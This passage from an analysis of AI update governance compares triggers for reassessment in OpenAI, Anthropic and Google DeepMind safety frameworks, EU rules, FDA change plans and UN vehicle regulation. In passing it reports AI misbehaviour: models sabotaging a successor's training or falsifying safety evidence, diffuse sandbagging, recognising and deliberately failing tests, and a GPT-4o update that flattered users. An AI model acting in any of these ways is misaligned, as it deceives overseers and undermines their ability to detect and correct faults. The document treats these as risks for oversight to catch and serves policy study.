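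OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and sorts models into three tiers. It has no such tiers for manipulation. It argues that many manipulation risks "are best addressed through system level mitigations", such as monitoring after deployment, rather than through evaluations beforehand. It explains this only briefly, giving influence operations as an example and describing its methods for assessing manipulation as early-stage. The Russian and Iranian campaigns support this view, because most of the operators' requests looked legitimate.

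Zvi had already objected to the removal of persuasion in 2025, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Zvi agrees that society has to deal with many aspects of the problem, but doubts that any social response could cope with a model that can convince almost anyone. The post also argues that a preparedness framework is meant to evaluate risks long before they become problems. OpenAI's own o3 model described the company's reasoning as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. A chatbot's opinion is weak evidence, but the argument about timing applies equally to the 2026 framework, because a developer that only monitors its model learns how persuasive it is after people have been exposed to it.

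The disagreement is partly about different questions. Only monitoring can show who is using a model to run a campaign, but a test can show whether a new version is more persuasive than the old one. Suppose the old version changes the minds of 20% of volunteers, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 25%. The sample-size formula for comparing two success rates gives about 1,090 people per version. A large company could run a trial of that size, and the experiments on flattery by Cheng and colleagues involved a similar number of people in total. The trial would not reproduce a campaign that lasts for months, but it would provide evidence that monitoring lacks, because people who have changed their minds rarely report it as a fault.

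The EU code also makes it hard to rely on monitoring alone. It lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must always assess, and calls for model evaluations as part of that assessment. In September 2025, Google took a different course from OpenAI by adding a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026), Anthropic publishes a report on catastrophic risks every three to six months instead of with each release. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model in internal use, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that the model poses a significantly greater risk from misaligned behaviour or automated research.

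Comparing each model with those already analysed, not just its immediate predecessor, helps catch small changes that add up. An earlier version of the policy served the same purpose by requiring a comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic had extended the interval from three months because it found that the shorter one forced teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods.

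Neither of the current triggers mentions reversibility, but one of Anthropic's risk thresholds depends on it. It covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage and so "irreversibly" raise the odds of a later catastrophe. For instance, a model that works inside an AI company might manipulate the training of its successor or the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic lists several kinds of evidence a developer could offer, including tests showing that its models cannot commit irreversible sabotage, "which would generally mean unnoticed". The two grounds nearly coincide here, because staff who discover the tampering in time can undo the damage by discarding the successor and training it again.

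Anthropic goes further for AI systems that can automate most research. It recommends very high standards of evidence, including a thorough check for manipulation, because by then AI may have produced much of the evidence about its own safety and may be able to falsify it. Of the policies considered here, this one most directly calls for stronger evidence on the ground that a failure would be hard to detect. However, it is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. Anthropic's first policy was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

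Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates reversible from irreversible threats from models used inside the company, and argues separately that its protections are likely to limit each kind. It also gives diffuse sandbagging, in which a model does slightly worse work across many tasks, its own treatment. This makes sense because any single piece of poor work need not look suspicious. Anthropic also reviews models before internal use, when they are still easy to withdraw.

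In late November, Anthropic described a precaution that applies even earlier. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company assesses the safety and "monitorability" of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training. If a new training method made a model's written reasoning unreadable, every monitor that relied on that reasoning would lose recall, and later faults of many kinds would take longer to find. Testing for this before training protects the developer's ability to detect problems it has not yet thought of. Anthropic also delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its protections could keep pace.

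Google DeepMind bases its Frontier Safety Framework on critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has added lower, "tracked" tiers for some risks, including chemical and biological weapons and misalignment. A lower tier can give staff time to prepare before a model becomes dangerous, which is most valuable when the harm would be hard to undo.

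Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies both kinds of threshold to a recent model. For weapons risks, it also considers whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately did badly on them. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Google mainly assesses what the model can do. A change that made the model's faults much harder to notice but did not affect its capabilities would not by itself bring the model closer to a capability threshold.

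### The European Union's rules

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Companies sign it voluntarily to show they comply with the AI Act. The Act's duties for such models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

The code has two levels of testing. Under Measure 1.2, signatories run lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, at trigger points they define in advance. A trigger point might be a certain amount of time or training compute, a stage of development, wider user access, or new tools. These evaluations do not have to meet the code's full technical standards.

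Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before they first place a model on the market. They have to repeat it under the conditions in Measure 7.6, mainly when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code's examples include:

- a material change in the model's capabilities or behavioural tendencies, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computing power per answer
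- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- new evidence that the earlier evaluations were materially inaccurate.

A developer that changes a model deliberately has to finish the new assessment before offering the changed model on the market. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. For their most capable models, signatories generally also update their reports to the EU's AI Office every six months, which can catch small changes that add up.

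Difficulty of reversal appears in Appendix 1.2, which describes the characteristics of systemic risks, rather than among these examples. A risk has this contributing characteristic if its harm would be permanent or would take extraordinary effort to repair. Another contributing characteristic is speed, since harm that spreads rapidly can outpace any response. Like OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable", these characteristics help identify serious types of risk but do not rank changes. Publishing a hosted model's weights would still normally call for a full assessment, because it materially changes how people can use the model.

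The conditions are broad enough to include a change in behaviour without any gain in capability, so in principle they could cover an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter users. But the developer needs a reason to think that its earlier assessment no longer holds, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have provided one. The conditions would be even less likely to catch a fault like Anthropic's misrouted requests, which arose in the serving software and left the model unchanged. The first evidence of such a fault would probably come from monitoring.

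The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help select job applicants. A provider must repeat the formal compliance check after a "substantial modification", which is a change that alters the system's intended purpose, or one that affects its compliance and that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider described in advance do not count. The same definition applies to a small change to a hosted system and a permanent change to thousands of devices.

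Yet the Act does use reversibility in Article 7, which lists what the Commission has to consider before adding new uses to the high-risk category. One factor is how easily people can correct or reverse the system's results. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. A developer could apply the same rule when grading remaining harm, to stop an optimistic team from classing an injury as repairable just because money can compensate for it.

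The requirements for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

### Medical devices and vehicles

Medical device makers in the United States normally need new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that improves through retraining, this could mean a new application every few months. Since 2022, US law has therefore allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

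Under the FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, a manufacturer's plan for changing a device has three parts: a description of the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans, and wants to retrain it on images from new scanners. In its plan, the company could commit to releasing a new version only if the software still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of scans. Adding a new purpose, such as detecting fractures, would require a separate application.

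This system is better than deciding after the results are in, because the company commits to a standard before it has a new version to sell. The plan can also cover both grounds, since a manufacturer can include monitoring after release and a procedure for returning to the earlier version. The law also allows the FDA to require notification if a device does not work as intended under the plan. But whether a change needs a new application depends on whether it is within the plan and how it could affect safety, not separately on whether hospitals could undo it. The approach also suits changes that a company can foresee. A chatbot's developer could plan for routine retraining, but hardly for every new way a model might misbehave.

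UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates for vehicles, requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing updates and to determine whether each update affects any characteristic for which the vehicle has official approval. If it does, they may need to have the approval extended. If an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. The vehicle may start such an update only if it has enough power to finish and, if necessary, to recover.

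This makes recovery a condition of release, as Collingridge's advice on correctable decisions would suggest, instead of a reason for more testing. A similar requirement might have spared CrowdStrike's customers much of their manual work if their computers had treated repeated crashes as a failed update. But the requirement covers only failed installations. If an update installs correctly but makes the car brake slightly too late, the car does not have to restore the old version, and the manufacturer would have to notice the fault through tests, accident reports or data from the vehicles. Aviation has gone further on detection by limiting how long a dangerous fault may stay hidden.

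### Sorting updates by what they add

The Future Society, a nonprofit, has proposed a general rule for AI updates in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI website. The article draws on 143 changelogs (published lists of changes) from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. The researchers sorted the updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of systemic risk in the EU's rules.

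They found that 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk, through new features, greater capabilities or wider deployment. Only 4.8% focused on improving safety and security. On average, updated models scored 10.2% higher than the original releases in accuracy on graduate-level questions and 32.3% higher on mathematical reasoning.

The 61.1% figure is based on a judgment about what updates could do, so it doesn't measure how many caused harm. For example, a new app for a harmless model may count as wider deployment. The low share of safety updates also doesn't show how much effort companies put into safety, since they may do much of that work before a model's first release or leave it out of the changelog. The study does show that developers make many potentially important changes between major releases, when outsiders watch less closely.

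The proposal has three tiers. Updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring a model to new platforms would require a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools would require a simplified assessment or none. The proposal also aims to encourage safety improvements. It recommends standard documentation for every change and monitoring of how updates affect behaviour over time.

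The top tier may be too large. It covers the same kinds of change that the researchers counted as potentially raising risk, so about three in five updates could need a comprehensive assessment. Their examples include a longer limit on Claude's answers and the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones. A developer could withdraw the first within minutes, and the second gives more people access to a model already in use. If both needed the same assessment as an irreversible release, specialists would have less time to assess the irreversible release, where they are needed most.

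The lowest tier has the opposite problem. Anthropic's caching change in Claude Code was meant to make a developer tool more efficient, so it might have escaped assessment altogether. A safety improvement can also do harm, for example if a new filter blocks people in a crisis from getting help. Testing is meant to find effects that developers did not intend, and a label based on their intentions leaves these out.

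Adding the two grounds would correct some of these errors. A developer could first sort an update by what it adds, then move it up a tier if a fault would be hard to notice or undo. A change in the top tier could move down if staff could see its likely faults quickly, withdraw it at once and repair any harm. The caching change would have moved up because its effects resembled normal variation, and the change to longer answers could have moved down. The Future Society itself asks for clear thresholds for new assessments, and a developer can at least estimate detection and recovery times.

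The table compares the current rules and the proposal.

| Rule or proposal | What triggers more testing or review of a change | Role of reversibility | Role of detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A possible new danger threshold, or new conditions of use that make the old assessment inapplicable | Helps select which risks to track; releasing weights can trigger a new assessment | Harms that nobody can measure are not tracked; fast monitoring can count as a safeguard |
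| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | A possible move to a higher risk tier | No separate trigger | Prefers monitoring to earlier tests for many manipulation risks |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A model significantly more capable than those already analysed, or significantly riskier in internal use | Part of the threshold for sabotage | Unnoticed sabotage generally counts as irreversible; stricter evidence where AI could falsify it |
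| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Capabilities near a tracked or critical level | No separate role in the capability levels | Recent testing considers whether the model recognises tests |
| EU code of practice | Grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds | Helps identify systemic risks | Incidents and flawed evaluations can trigger reassessment |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Helps decide which uses are high-risk | No part in the definition of substantial modification |
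| FDA change control plans | A significant change outside the approved plan | The plan can include a return to the old version | The plan can include monitoring and notification |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | An effect on approved characteristics of the vehicle | Restoration or a safe state required after a failed update | Covers failed installation, not subtle faults in driving |
| The Future Society's proposal | New capabilities, features or platforms | Not used to set the tiers | Recommends monitoring, but does not use it to set the tiers |
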